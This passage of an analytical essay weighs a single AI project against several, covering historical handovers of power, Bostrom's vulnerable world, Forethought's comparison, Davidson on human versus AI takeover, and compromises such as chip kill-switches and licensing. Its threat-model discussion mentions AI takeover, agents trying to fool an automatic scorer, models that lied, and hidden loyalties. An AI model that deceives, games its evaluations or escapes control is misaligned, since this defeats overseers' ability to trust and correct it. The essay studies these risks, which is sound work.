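Agreement also gets harder as the number of actors grows. If each has an independent 90% chance of accepting a merger, three will all accept about 73% of the time, but twenty will do so only about 12% of the time. A dominant actor could skip the negotiations and disable everyone else's chips, as in what Altman called the "Eliezer plan". Unlike extinction, proliferation might be reversible in that way, but only by creating the concentration that the asymmetry is used to argue against.

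### Rulers who gave up power

Powerful people sometimes give up power. In November 1976, a year after the death of the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco, the parliament he had created voted by 425 to 59 for a law that replaced it with an elected one. Spain's king and prime minister both wanted the reform. Strikes were spreading, and Spain hoped to join the European Community, which did not accept dictatorships. Many deputies could also expect careers under the new system.

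Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, ended martial law in 1987 and won the first direct presidential election in 1996. The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argued in *The Strength to Concede* (2013) that strong ruling parties may accept democracy because they expect to do well in it. This somewhat supports the hope that a secure ruler could safely be generous. But the Kuomintang faced growing opposition and depended on the United States for protection from China.

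Elites can share power out of fear as well as confidence. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave more people the vote because they were afraid of revolution. A promise of higher wages or lower taxes would not have satisfied the poor, since the elites could have broken it once the danger passed, while the vote was harder to take back.

The closest historical parallel to a monopoly on advanced AI is probably the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. In 1946 the United States proposed to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority and destroy its own bombs, but only after inspections and punishments were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side trusted the other enough to go first, and the monopoly ended in 1949 when the Soviet Union built its own bomb. A sole controller of advanced AI might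 similarly want to share its power but fear what others would do with it.

In Spain, Taiwan and nineteenth-century Europe, the people who gained power already had something to offer rulers or threaten them with. If AI did all the work and fighting, people in their position would have much less. A ruler might still step down out of conscience or a wish to be admired. If AI could reliably enforce an amnesty, it could also remove one common reason rulers cling to office, the fear of prison or revenge.

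Another possibility is to set a date in advance for giving up power. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, suggested that the best path might be to build an AI guardian to hold off the Singularity, the point at which technology would advance beyond human understanding. The guardian would be slightly smarter than people, watch for dangerous technology, and hand over control to a better AI after 200 years. In the LessWrong discussion *Does Humanity Need an AI-Nanny?*, one reader objected that the better AI would itself be a dangerous technology, and that preparing it would take the kind of research the guardian was supposed to restrain. Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a guardian that holds off the Singularity for ever, which people might not be able to tell apart from the temporary kind during the first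 200 years.

Governments have occasionally kept to a date set generations earlier. In 1898 Britain leased most of the territory of Hong Kong from China for 99 years. It gave back the whole colony when the lease ran out in 1997, though by then China was strong enough to have taken it anyway.

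## Are the dangers of one actor worse than the dangers of many?

Keeping several AI developers for now makes sense only if the world can survive having them. Each developer may cut its safety work short for fear that a rival will release first. Countries with powerful AI may go to war. Every extra developer also gives more people a chance to get hold of AI that can design weapons. If these dangers are great enough, even a poorly governed monopoly could be the safer choice.

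In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capabilities could soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that stops for three months to investigate a worrying result bears all the losses, while its rivals can learn from what it finds and take its customers. A developer with no rivals could stop without losing customers to a competitor.

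The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* considers what would happen if many people could build AGI. Individuals may one day have much more computing power, and AI researchers share their knowledge freely, partly because secretive organisations find it harder to recruit. If an unsafe AGI were also much easier to build than a safe one, everyone's safety could depend on the least careful builder.

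### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument for a world authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nearly all the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear bombs turned out to need scarce materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery.

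According to his hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone condemns, and no world body can reliably stop states. People's motives also vary so much that a few would use almost any weapon. If one person in a million would set off a home-made nuclear bomb, that is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

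Governments might also use a black ball. If a new weapon let whoever struck first destroy a rival safely, even a peaceful state might attack because it feared the other side was about to.

Bostrom thinks the most general protection would combine extremely effective policing with strong global governance. As an example of this policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings for signs of danger. He accepts that such surveillance could help a tyranny last. He argues only that nobody should be confident the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

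Bostrom's argument supports an authority that can stop dangerous uses of technology, but that authority need not be the only owner of advanced AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Five years earlier, President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but even now only nine do. However, the precedent is less helpful for technology that is easy to hide or copy, which is the kind that worries Bostrom most.

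### One bad apple or one good one?

A commenter on Forethought's post about merging Western AI projects uses Bostrom's urn to argue for a single, tightly controlled process. Each new AGI is a ball that may be aligned or misaligned, so more projects mean more chances of drawing a misaligned one. Under the single process, developers would inspect each AGI carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and build no others until they were confident that the new ones would be safe.

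This argument depends on attack being easier than defence. The reader believes that if equally strong actors tried to destroy and to protect humanity, the destroyers would win, so an aligned AGI would be little help if someone else built a misaligned one three months later. Some of the evidence is weak. The reader mentions that assassins have killed several US presidents, but those murders never brought down the American government. Engineered diseases, another of the reader's examples, are more worrying because they could spread before anyone had a treatment.

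One of the post's two authors answered that a single responsible company might make the others safer. It could find a way to align AI and share it, or show that careful development can be profitable, which would leave the others without an excuse. It could also publish convincing evidence that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. The author would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. But the other three projects would not have solved it, so this is a good choice only if the two can contain the three.

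The reader doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors and saw no sign of a race to be the safest. The author later partly agreed, because several companies had released models that lied blatantly and customers had used them anyway. The author had accepted from the start that one bad actor might matter more once AI could design weapons able to end the world. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will be able to do this and whether the good projects can prepare in time.

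### Could rivals slow down together?

Events in late 2026 provide some evidence on whether competing companies can slow down. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

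Carrying it out was much harder. The obstacles Huamani and Chan mention in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) are competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement (*AI leaders beg*, an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan, 2026).

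Individual companies slowed down a little. OpenAI paused in September and later complained that this had put it at a disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued on 30 November that the size of the risks depends on how people build AI, not only on whether they build it. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its weight security and alignment. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

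Six weeks is little time to solve a hard research problem, but it is a long delay in this competition, where the median leading model has kept first place for only about seven weeks. The delay is also difficult for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin, and that the company released new models in September and November as usual. The post concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

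Amodei wants Congress to go further by requiring risk assessments, outside audits, independent evaluators inside the laboratories, and safety standards that get stricter as models become more capable. A government authority would be able to block training or release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait.

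A fixed wait between models slows a very fast developer much more than an ordinary one. Suppose each model is essential for building the next. A 60-day wait would cut a company that needs 30 days per model from about 12 models a year to four, while a company that needs 180 days would fall from two a year to about one and a half. The rule could stop a leader from turning a short lead into an enormous one, without merging developers.

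David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories could afford to comply with the rules and small ones could not. Rules meant to slow a race could therefore reduce the number of competitors. The blogger thezvi makes nearly the opposite complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei says Anthropic competes at the frontier partly so that others will copy its safety practices, but thezvi replies that competing there also draws others into racing towards superintelligence.

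Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

If Lifland is right, merging the American companies would not solve the main problem. The companies would no longer need an agreement to stop competing with one another, but China would still be a rival. The government that would probably oversee the merger has also been reluctant to slow down. The laboratory heads who called for a slower pace wanted common rules for separate companies, and there is no evidence so far that a single American project would have paused for longer than Anthropic did.

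### Forethought's comparison

In a Forethought post first published in December 2024, Hadshar and Davidson compare one Western AGI project with several. They count development as centralised if only one project trains the underlying models, whether the government merges the existing projects or shuts down all but the leader.

They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western projects, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project might still compete, and a government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

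The effect on racing with China is less clear. Combining every Western company's chips in one project could lengthen the American lead and so reduce the pressure to race. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project down, and China might speed up too.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Without rivals, the single project would have less reason to sell its best AI, so the rest of the world might have much weaker AI and less ability to shape its own future.

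Security could go either way, because a merged project would be harder to rob but a more tempting target. Their tentative verdict is that centralising is "probably net bad", because they think the extra concentration of power would outweigh modest benefits elsewhere. They say they could easily be wrong, for example if:

- only a single project could be made secure enough;
- governments proved unable to regulate a race between Western companies;
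- China failed to speed up much, so that a merger really did lengthen the American lead;
- somebody designed a single project whose limits its leaders could not ignore;
- AI takeover or world-ending weapons turned out to be likely enough to outweigh the danger from concentrated power.

The last of these may be the most important. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people who study it, and they haven't modelled the trade-off. They also mention an odd case in which a merger would spread power more widely. If separate American companies would have gained a big enough lead for the United States to dominate the world, a slow, bureaucratic merged project might let China catch up. They give this little weight because it requires many things to happen.

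Overall, they think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. An accountable single project with strong limits could be better than several reckless companies, and several well-regulated companies could be better than a monopoly run by a small group close to the president.

### The best objections to Forethought's verdict

One reader says Forethought left out the most important consideration, that a merger would probably slow AI progress massively. Hadshar and Davidson had treated a slowdown as a drawback because it might shorten the American lead, but anyone who thinks alignment researchers need more time would see it as a major benefit.

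One reader points to nuclear fusion, saying that progress slowed to a crawl after governments concentrated their money on one kind of reactor and stopped most research on alternatives. Another replies that fusion was hard and had to wait for better materials and electronics. The Manhattan Project moved very fast, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it. AI doesn't closely resemble either case, because several well-funded companies are already building it and a merger would combine their computing power. Even if bureaucracy slowed a merged project, it might delay safety research as much as everything else.

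Another objection is that one project is easier to pause than several. If its researchers saw early signs that an AI was scheming against them, they would have to convince only one set of leaders to stop, and no competitor would overtake them while they investigated. This is a serious advantage if the leaders listen, but other readers doubted that they would. One thought Trump would appoint somebody who didn't understand or care about the dangers, and called a merger under those conditions a bad idea.

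Other objections concern Forethought's method. One reader points out that the risks depend more on how capable an AI is than on the date, so a fair comparison would be between one project and several at the same level of capability. A merged project might reach that level sooner and have less time to prepare, but it might also handle it more safely. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a national project would alarm China more than private companies with equally capable AI would, because it would show that the United States meant to win.

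Another reader thinks the verdict depends entirely on AI takeover being unlikely. If the first superintelligence is likely to escape control, the number of projects matters less than the quality of the project that builds it. Hadshar and Davidson answer that a higher risk of takeover still wouldn't make a merger clearly better, since merging might intensify the race with China. That answer is reasonable, but a higher risk would make their case for several projects much weaker.

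### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Extinction is usually seen as the worst outcome of having many actors, and permanent tyranny as the worst outcome of having one. But a single project could also build an AI that kills everyone, and one of several rivals could win and become a tyrant. Merging rival projects into one therefore changes the chances of both extinction and tyranny.

Let e be the number of percentage points by which a merger reduces the chance of extinction, and t the number by which it raises the chance of permanent tyranny. Let w be how bad the tyranny is compared with extinction, where 1 means equally bad. Ignoring everything else, the merger is worth it if

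e > w × t

Suppose a merger cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 6% but raises the chance of tyranny from 3% to 10%. Extinction risk falls by 4 percentage points and tyranny risk rises by 7, so the merger is better only if tyranny is less than about 57% (4/7) as bad as extinction. If the merger cut the chance of extinction to 2% instead, it would be better as long as tyranny was less than about 14% worse than extinction.

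Nobody knows e or t, and better forecasts wouldn't settle the disagreement about w, which is moral. Someone who thinks a poor life under a dictator is far better than no life might set w at 0.2. Ord ranks inescapable dystopia alongside extinction, which would put w near 1, and it could be higher for a regime that tortured people on a vast scale.

### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

One reader of Forethought's post would prefer almost any human group in charge to an accidental loss of control to AI. Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he presents as a rough note. This disagreement matters because having several projects is supposed to protect people mainly from a human ruler, while supporters of a single careful project mainly hope to avoid a misaligned AI.

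Davidson finds that current models behave more patiently, honestly and selflessly than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI for being helpful and kind. Developers can also watch an AI's behaviour much more closely than society can watch a person's.

But an AI that took over would not be an average one, since it would have escaped its developers' efforts to control it. Davidson thinks AI values could also vary more than human values do. Suppose we score values so that higher is better, and people average 0 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a bell curve and only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. In this example, AI rulers would have worse values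 than human rulers on average, even though AI systems in general have better values than people.

Davidson then explains why this might be too pessimistic about AI. More power would help almost anyone with ambitious long-term goals, so whether they seize it depends largely on whether they respect laws and other people's freedom. Training might give an AI fairly good goals without giving it that respect. In the extreme case where a takeover revealed nothing about an AI's goals, AI rulers would still average 1.

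People willing to seize the world are more likely than most to be narcissistic, ruthless or vengeful. Davidson thinks a human ruler is more likely than an AI to torture people out of sadism or revenge, and more likely to make catastrophic mistakes, though good AI advice could prevent some of those mistakes. But a ruler with complete security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to hurt anyone.

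Davidson's main caveat is that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. An AI might then care more about finishing projects or using resources efficiently than about people. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents tried to fool an automatic scorer, adds to this worry.

In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader replies that he may be right if alignment is fairly easy but wrong if it is hard, because hard alignment would make an AI takeover more likely and the AI's values worse. Another reader objects that AI systems trained by reward often learn a goal their trainers did not intend. One system trained to recognise tumours, for example, learned to recognise the rulers in the photographs. Nobody knows whether a much more capable AI's mistaken goals would make sense to people.

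The same reader thinks an AI ruler would be much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, because almost no competent human wants everybody dead. A third participant replies that past conquerors needed other people, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if AI had let him replace anyone he liked. The reader answers that even then, the survivors' descendants might one day live in a better world, while extinction would end that possibility. This reply is strong if the regime could eventually fall, but much weaker if AI had made it permanent.

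It is also unclear how much we can infer from the pleasant behavior of current models. In another copy of the thread, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a reader quotes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in a game where people cooperated 37% of the time. In a different experiment, groups of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to cooperate with one another. These are old models, and they had no real money to lose. A model that cooperates in a game might behave differently if it ruled the world, and no experiment can safely test that.

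Davidson makes a good case that human control isn't automatically better, but his lean towards AI rulers is hard to accept without stronger evidence about the goals highly capable AI would have. People know more about human motives, including the terrible ones. If the two kinds of takeover are about equally bad, the choice between one project and several depends mostly on how likely either kind is under each arrangement.

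### What decides the matter

The choice depends on several facts about AI and politics that nobody can yet establish with confidence:

| Condition | When it favours one project | When it favours several | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard alignment is | If it is hard, because one careful project could make fewer risky attempts and stop more easily | If it is fairly easy, because the people controlling AI would then be the main danger | Unclear. Developers can't guarantee alignment, but no AI has come close to taking over the world |
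| Whether attack beats defence | If attack is much easier, because one bad system or person could do irreparable harm | If defence works, because sound systems could contain a bad one | Mixed. AI has helped defenders fix software, but that says little about engineered diseases |
| How fast progress runs | If it is too fast for rivals to agree on limits | If it is slow enough for rivals to stay close and regulators to learn | Disputed. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily, but Amodei sees drastic progress since the summer of 2026 |
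| Who the single actor would be | If it is a coalition whose members can overrule its leaders and withdraw | If it is one company or head of government | Favours several. An American merger would probably bring the project closer to the president |
| How well regulated the alternative is | If the companies would race without enforceable rules | If regulators could stop unsafe training and protect the weights | Favours one for now. The White House accord was voluntary, and no new US law followed in the next two months |

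Some of these conditions make both one actor and many actors more dangerous. If alignment is hard, each extra project is dangerous, but so is depending on one project whose AI nobody else can contain. Fast progress makes it harder for companies to reach agreement, but also harder to correct a mistake in choosing the single actor.

The weak regulation of 2026 is a worse argument for a merger than it seems. Forethought points out that both arrangements need a competent US government to go well, either to supervise the companies or to run the project. A government that couldn't write enforceable rules for three companies would probably struggle to write them for its own monopoly, and it would have more reason to ignore them.

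There are also options between one project and a great many. In the later exchange about models that lied, the Forethought author who had defended several projects said further conversations had made them more worried about racing. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

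## Is there a workable path between concentration and proliferation?

The Forethought author who thought two AI projects were probably better than one, and also better than six, was looking for a middle path between concentration and proliferation. Other writers have also looked for such a path and tend to call it narrow. A middle path helps only if it exists and something keeps the world on it.

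### A corridor and a path

*The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, is about states and societies in general. Acemoglu and Robinson borrow Thomas Hobbes's word "Leviathan" for the state, and call it "absent" when it is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights and "despotic" when it is too strong for anyone to resist. They argue that liberty survives only in the corridor between the two, while state and society are both strong enough to push back against each other.

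*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) plots the power of civil society against the power of the state and uses AI models to trace countries' routes since 1789. Britain moved within the corridor in the 1830s. Parliament had strengthened the state in 1829 by giving London a professional police force. The growth of manufacturing towns, newspapers and political unions strengthened society, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote. State and society can therefore both gain power at once, because the total is not fixed.

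*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use AI to watch every camera and punish every minor offence. Tesla recalled its self-driving software in 2022 because it rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same and police let many of them go, but regulators could see that the software did it everywhere. In the other direction, people could use AI to create financial structures or false identities too intricate for officials to untangle. If private groups adopted AGI much faster than the government did, the state might no longer be able to govern.

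*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a reason to worry more about despotism. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and AI could replace those workers and soldiers.

In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Tristan Harris (2025) draws a different diagram. One axis, "Let It Rip", means spreading AI to everyone, which he expects to end in chaos. The other, "Lock It Down", means leaving AI to a few trusted companies or states, which he expects to end in dystopia. He wants a path on which power is "matched with responsibility at every level".

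The three ideas differ more than their names suggest. Acemoglu and Robinson make a historical claim about two forces that should both be strong. Bullock and colleagues apply that claim mainly to how governments use AI. Harris describes two ways to distribute AI, each dangerous if taken too far. Responsibility is on neither of his axes, so his diagram doesn't show where the path runs. His practical suggestions include product liability and whistleblower protection, which would be useful with any number of AI companies.

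Acemoglu and Robinson's original corridor also doesn't easily account for a powerful AI company. If the company overpowered the government, the Leviathan (the state) would be absent in their sense, but people would still be living under a despot.

### How many actors would be safest?

A simple invented model shows when a middle exists. Let k be the number of actors with advanced AI and m the chance that any one of them misuses it disastrously or lets somebody else do so. Let T be the chance of tyranny if there is only one actor, and suppose this chance falls in proportion as actors are added. Adding the two dangers gives a rough total:

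1 − (1 − m)ᵏ + T/k

With T at 30%, the total depends on m as follows:

| Number of actors | m = 2% | m = 10% | m = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 40% | **50%** |
| 2 | 19% | **34%** | 51% |
| 3 | 16% | 37% | 59% |
| 4 | **15%** | 42% | 67% |
| 6 | 16% | 52% | 79% |
| 10 | 21% | 68% | 92% |

If each actor has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, four actors are safest, though three or six would be almost as good. At 10%, two actors are safest. Above about 18%, there is no safer middle ground between concentration and proliferation, and a single actor is the least bad choice. At 20%, the total risk with a single actor is 50%.

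Making each actor safer reduces the total risk much more than choosing the right number of actors does. If m fell to 0.1%, the best number of actors would be about 17, and the total risk would be about 3.5%.

The weakest part of the model is T/k, because three companies under one president are not three independent obstacles to him or her. Suppose that 20 of the 30 percentage points of tyranny risk come from a head of state who could seize every company, however many there were. With m at 2%, the best number of companies would then be two, which would reduce the total risk only from 32% to 29%.

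In the model, tyranny and disastrous misuse are also equally bad, and a world that suffers both is counted twice. The model leaves out misaligned AI and the possibility that well-run projects could keep a bad one in check. Racing might make m rise with every new competitor. The model also assumes that all the actors are equally strong, but in reality the fourth could be too far behind to restrain the first.

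Nothing in the model keeps the number of actors at four, either. They could merge, or someone could leak the weights to thousands of others. *The Narrow Corridor of Stable Solutions in an Extended Osipov--Lanchester Model* (2025) studies a similar problem by adapting equations first used to describe two armies wearing each other down. In the adapted equations, when the strength of each side's effect on the other varies over time, the balance lasts only if buffers push the system away from both edges. The paper offers its political reading as an interpretation, not as evidence about real countries. Still, a middle path for AI would need buffers on both sides too, one against mergers and runaway leads and another against leaks and misuse.

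### Cotra's rules against secret leads

Cotra wants to limit what a leading company can keep to itself. Since she doubts that anyone could safely keep several companies level, she is interested in two rules:

- Companies would have to let anyone buy any model that they use internally.
- Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

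Under the sales rule, a company could not spend months speeding up its research with a model that nobody else had. The rule would work better alongside Amodei's proposed wait between models. If the company had to start selling the model at the beginning of the wait, rivals could be using it before the company's own research sped up.

The same rule would put dangerous models within reach of criminals. If Anthropic's own staff were using Claude Mythos Preview while its partners were still fixing vulnerabilities, the rule would have required Anthropic to sell the model to everyone, including people who wanted to exploit those vulnerabilities. In the formal model, the rule raises m, which lowers T. Lawmakers could instead require sales only to vetted rivals, public agencies and security researchers, but someone would have to decide who qualified.

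The rule also would not distribute computing power. A company could sell its best model to everyone and still run a million copies for itself, while most customers could afford only a few dozen.

The loyalty rule doesn't have these drawbacks, because it changes whom the AI obeys without spreading it further. It would be more useful against a chief executive than against a government that can rewrite the law.

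Cotra says a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules. Checking which models a company's staff use, and how the company trained them, requires a lot of access but no power to use the models. A verifier that also decided what the law required of an AI would be much more dangerous, because anyone who captured it could influence every company's models at once. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the executive branch deciding the details of what AI is aligned to and which models are released. An inspectorate that answered only to the president would make this easier. Requiring it to report to the legislature and the courts as well would make it harder for the president to misuse.

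American law in 2026 includes a small part of this. California's SB 53, which took effect in January, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also regularly send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report such dangers. These rules give officials some information about models the public can't buy, but the law doesn't require companies to sell those models or say whom the models should obey. Its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies this large. The White House accord is voluntary, so officials can't enforce it.

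### Buterin's defensive technology

Selling powerful models to everyone would be less dangerous if the world could withstand their misuse. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues for building this resilience by speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't give more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic.

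Buterin thinks defence and decentralisation each depend on the other. If everyone has powerful technology and attacking is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, and someone may eventually offer protection and never give up the power that comes with it. If a central authority provides the defences, that authority can itself be the danger.

He illustrates this with a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, people carry pocket testers that detect the virus, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, and the disease dies out within two months.

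A made-up example illustrates how such measures can combine to stop an outbreak without anyone being ordered to do anything. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters cut this to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that reduce total spread by 60%, each case leads to only 0.6 more, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, the same precautions would leave the figure at 1.2, and the outbreak would grow.

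Technology like this lowers m for every actor at once, so it could make room for more actors. But such technology is much easier to imagine for viruses and software than for a fast attack by robots or weapons that nobody has invented yet.

The d/acc approach also has no enforcer. The LessWrong post *reply to vitalik on d acc* objects that it depends on people building only the right technologies and on others continuing to approve of them for doing so, perhaps until 2200. Religions and markets have lasted that long, but incentives often shape culture, and offensive weapons will still be profitable. Governments could pay for defences that the market neglects without needing much power.

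Buterin says the most compelling objection to his original argument was that if superintelligence is only a few years away, the world can't wait for better vaccines and safer software, and must also slow down the dangerous technology. He first proposes legal liability for people who use AI and for the companies that develop or supply it, which usually have more money. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over to do catastrophic harm. This is harsh on victims of hacking, but it would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security. Courts are fairly safe enforcers because their power is spread among many judges, but they are weak against an actor strong enough to ignore them and against any disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

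If liability isn't enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and leave another's running.

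That last feature is clever because it lets the enforcers stop AI without letting them pick a winner. But any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 5% chance of refusing for a bad reason in a given year, the chance of a needless shutdown that year would be about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut this to about 0.7%, but two enforcers could then keep the chips running after the third had seen a real danger.

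Armies are the bigger problem. Buterin thinks they are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he points out that governments usually exempt their armies from safety rules. If a pause stopped every chip except military ones, it would give armies the monopoly it was supposed to prevent.

### One trainer and many sellers

Hadshar and Davidson allowed for another compromise, in which a single project trains the most powerful models and many companies adapt and sell them. A company that wanted a medical assistant, for example, could send the project its training examples, and the project would adjust the model on its own computers without releasing the weights. Customers could still choose among sellers, and the weights could be stolen from only one place.

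Licensed access, in which one project lets other companies adapt and sell its model, limits proliferation better than it limits concentration. The project could cut off a seller that criticised it, give its friends better terms or keep its strongest model for itself. A hidden loyalty in the original model might also survive the sellers' changes and end up in all their products.

A regulator could require equal treatment. Britain tried this with telephone lines, most of which BT owned. BT's Openreach division had to supply competitors on the same terms as BT. In 2016 the regulator, Ofcom, concluded that Openreach still had an incentive to favour BT, and a year later BT agreed to make it a legally separate company. Getting that far took more than ten years, even though BT obeyed the law and everyone understood the product. A regulator of the only AI trainer would need to know whether the project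 was holding back a better model, and might have to use the project's own AI to find out.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also put more weight on who uses AI than on who trains it. In November 2024 a congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell reply that secret, centralised development would concentrate power and make the public suspicious of AI. They prefer an open, civilian programme like the Apollo moon programme. It would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it and pay for research that companies neglect. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of US output a year, or roughly $100 billion in today's terms.

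Spreading skills and tools would give more people something to bargain with. But Chessen and Martell assume that AGI will be a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon" that brings victory just by existing. If they are wrong, a country full of skilled users would still be at the mercy of whoever had the best model. Apollo also had a single agency, NASA, in charge, and an AI programme run that way would need limits on its director too.

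### Ball's balance of power

Dean Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to advanced AI. In September 2026 he launched the team's blog with an essay on concentrated power, which he presents as his own view and not the company's. He argues that no company or small group should control the economy, but that it would be just as wrong if any malicious person could easily harm millions of others. He therefore thinks the most radical decentralisation imaginable is probably the wrong answer.

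Ball's model is the American Founders, who wanted to avoid too much concentration by "checking power against power, and ambition against ambition". He quotes James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers" won't stop people who want power, and concludes that other people need enough power to stop them. Ball also points out that the Founders borrowed their language from Newton's physics, in which moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun. The solar system is an odd example of balance, because the sun has more than 99% of the mass and no planet can restrain it, but Ball's argument doesn't depend on the comparison.

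Ball's principles are more specific about what to avoid than about what to build. He accepts that a few serious risks require collective action, but wants it to be as narrow and modest as possible. He also wants people to be able to trace an AI's high-stakes actions to a responsible human or organisation, while keeping the right to use AI anonymously in many settings. Car number plates work a little like this, since the police can identify a driver after a crash without following every journey. But someone has to keep the register, and an agency that could look up the owner of any AI agent at will would know a great deal about everyone. Requiring a court's permission for each search would help. Bullock and colleagues similarly suggest letting officials override privacy protections only in well-defined circumstances.

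Ball works for OpenAI, which could be part of an oligopoly, so there is reason to check whether his principles would restrain it. Some would, if anyone enforced them. For example, law that favoured small organisations over large ones would hurt OpenAI. But he doesn't yet say who would decide which risks were serious enough for collective action, and his team describes its work as unfinished. How modest that action can be also depends on m. If one person in a million could kill a city's population, a narrow set of rules would not be enough.

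The International Atomic Energy Agency shows how hard it is to give an enforcer the right amount of power. It inspects nuclear sites but has no weapons or troops, so people don't generally fear that it will take over the world. When North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002, the agency could only report the matter to the UN Security Council, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI inspectorate that could switch off chips would be much harder to ignore, but that power would also give others a reason to seize control of it.
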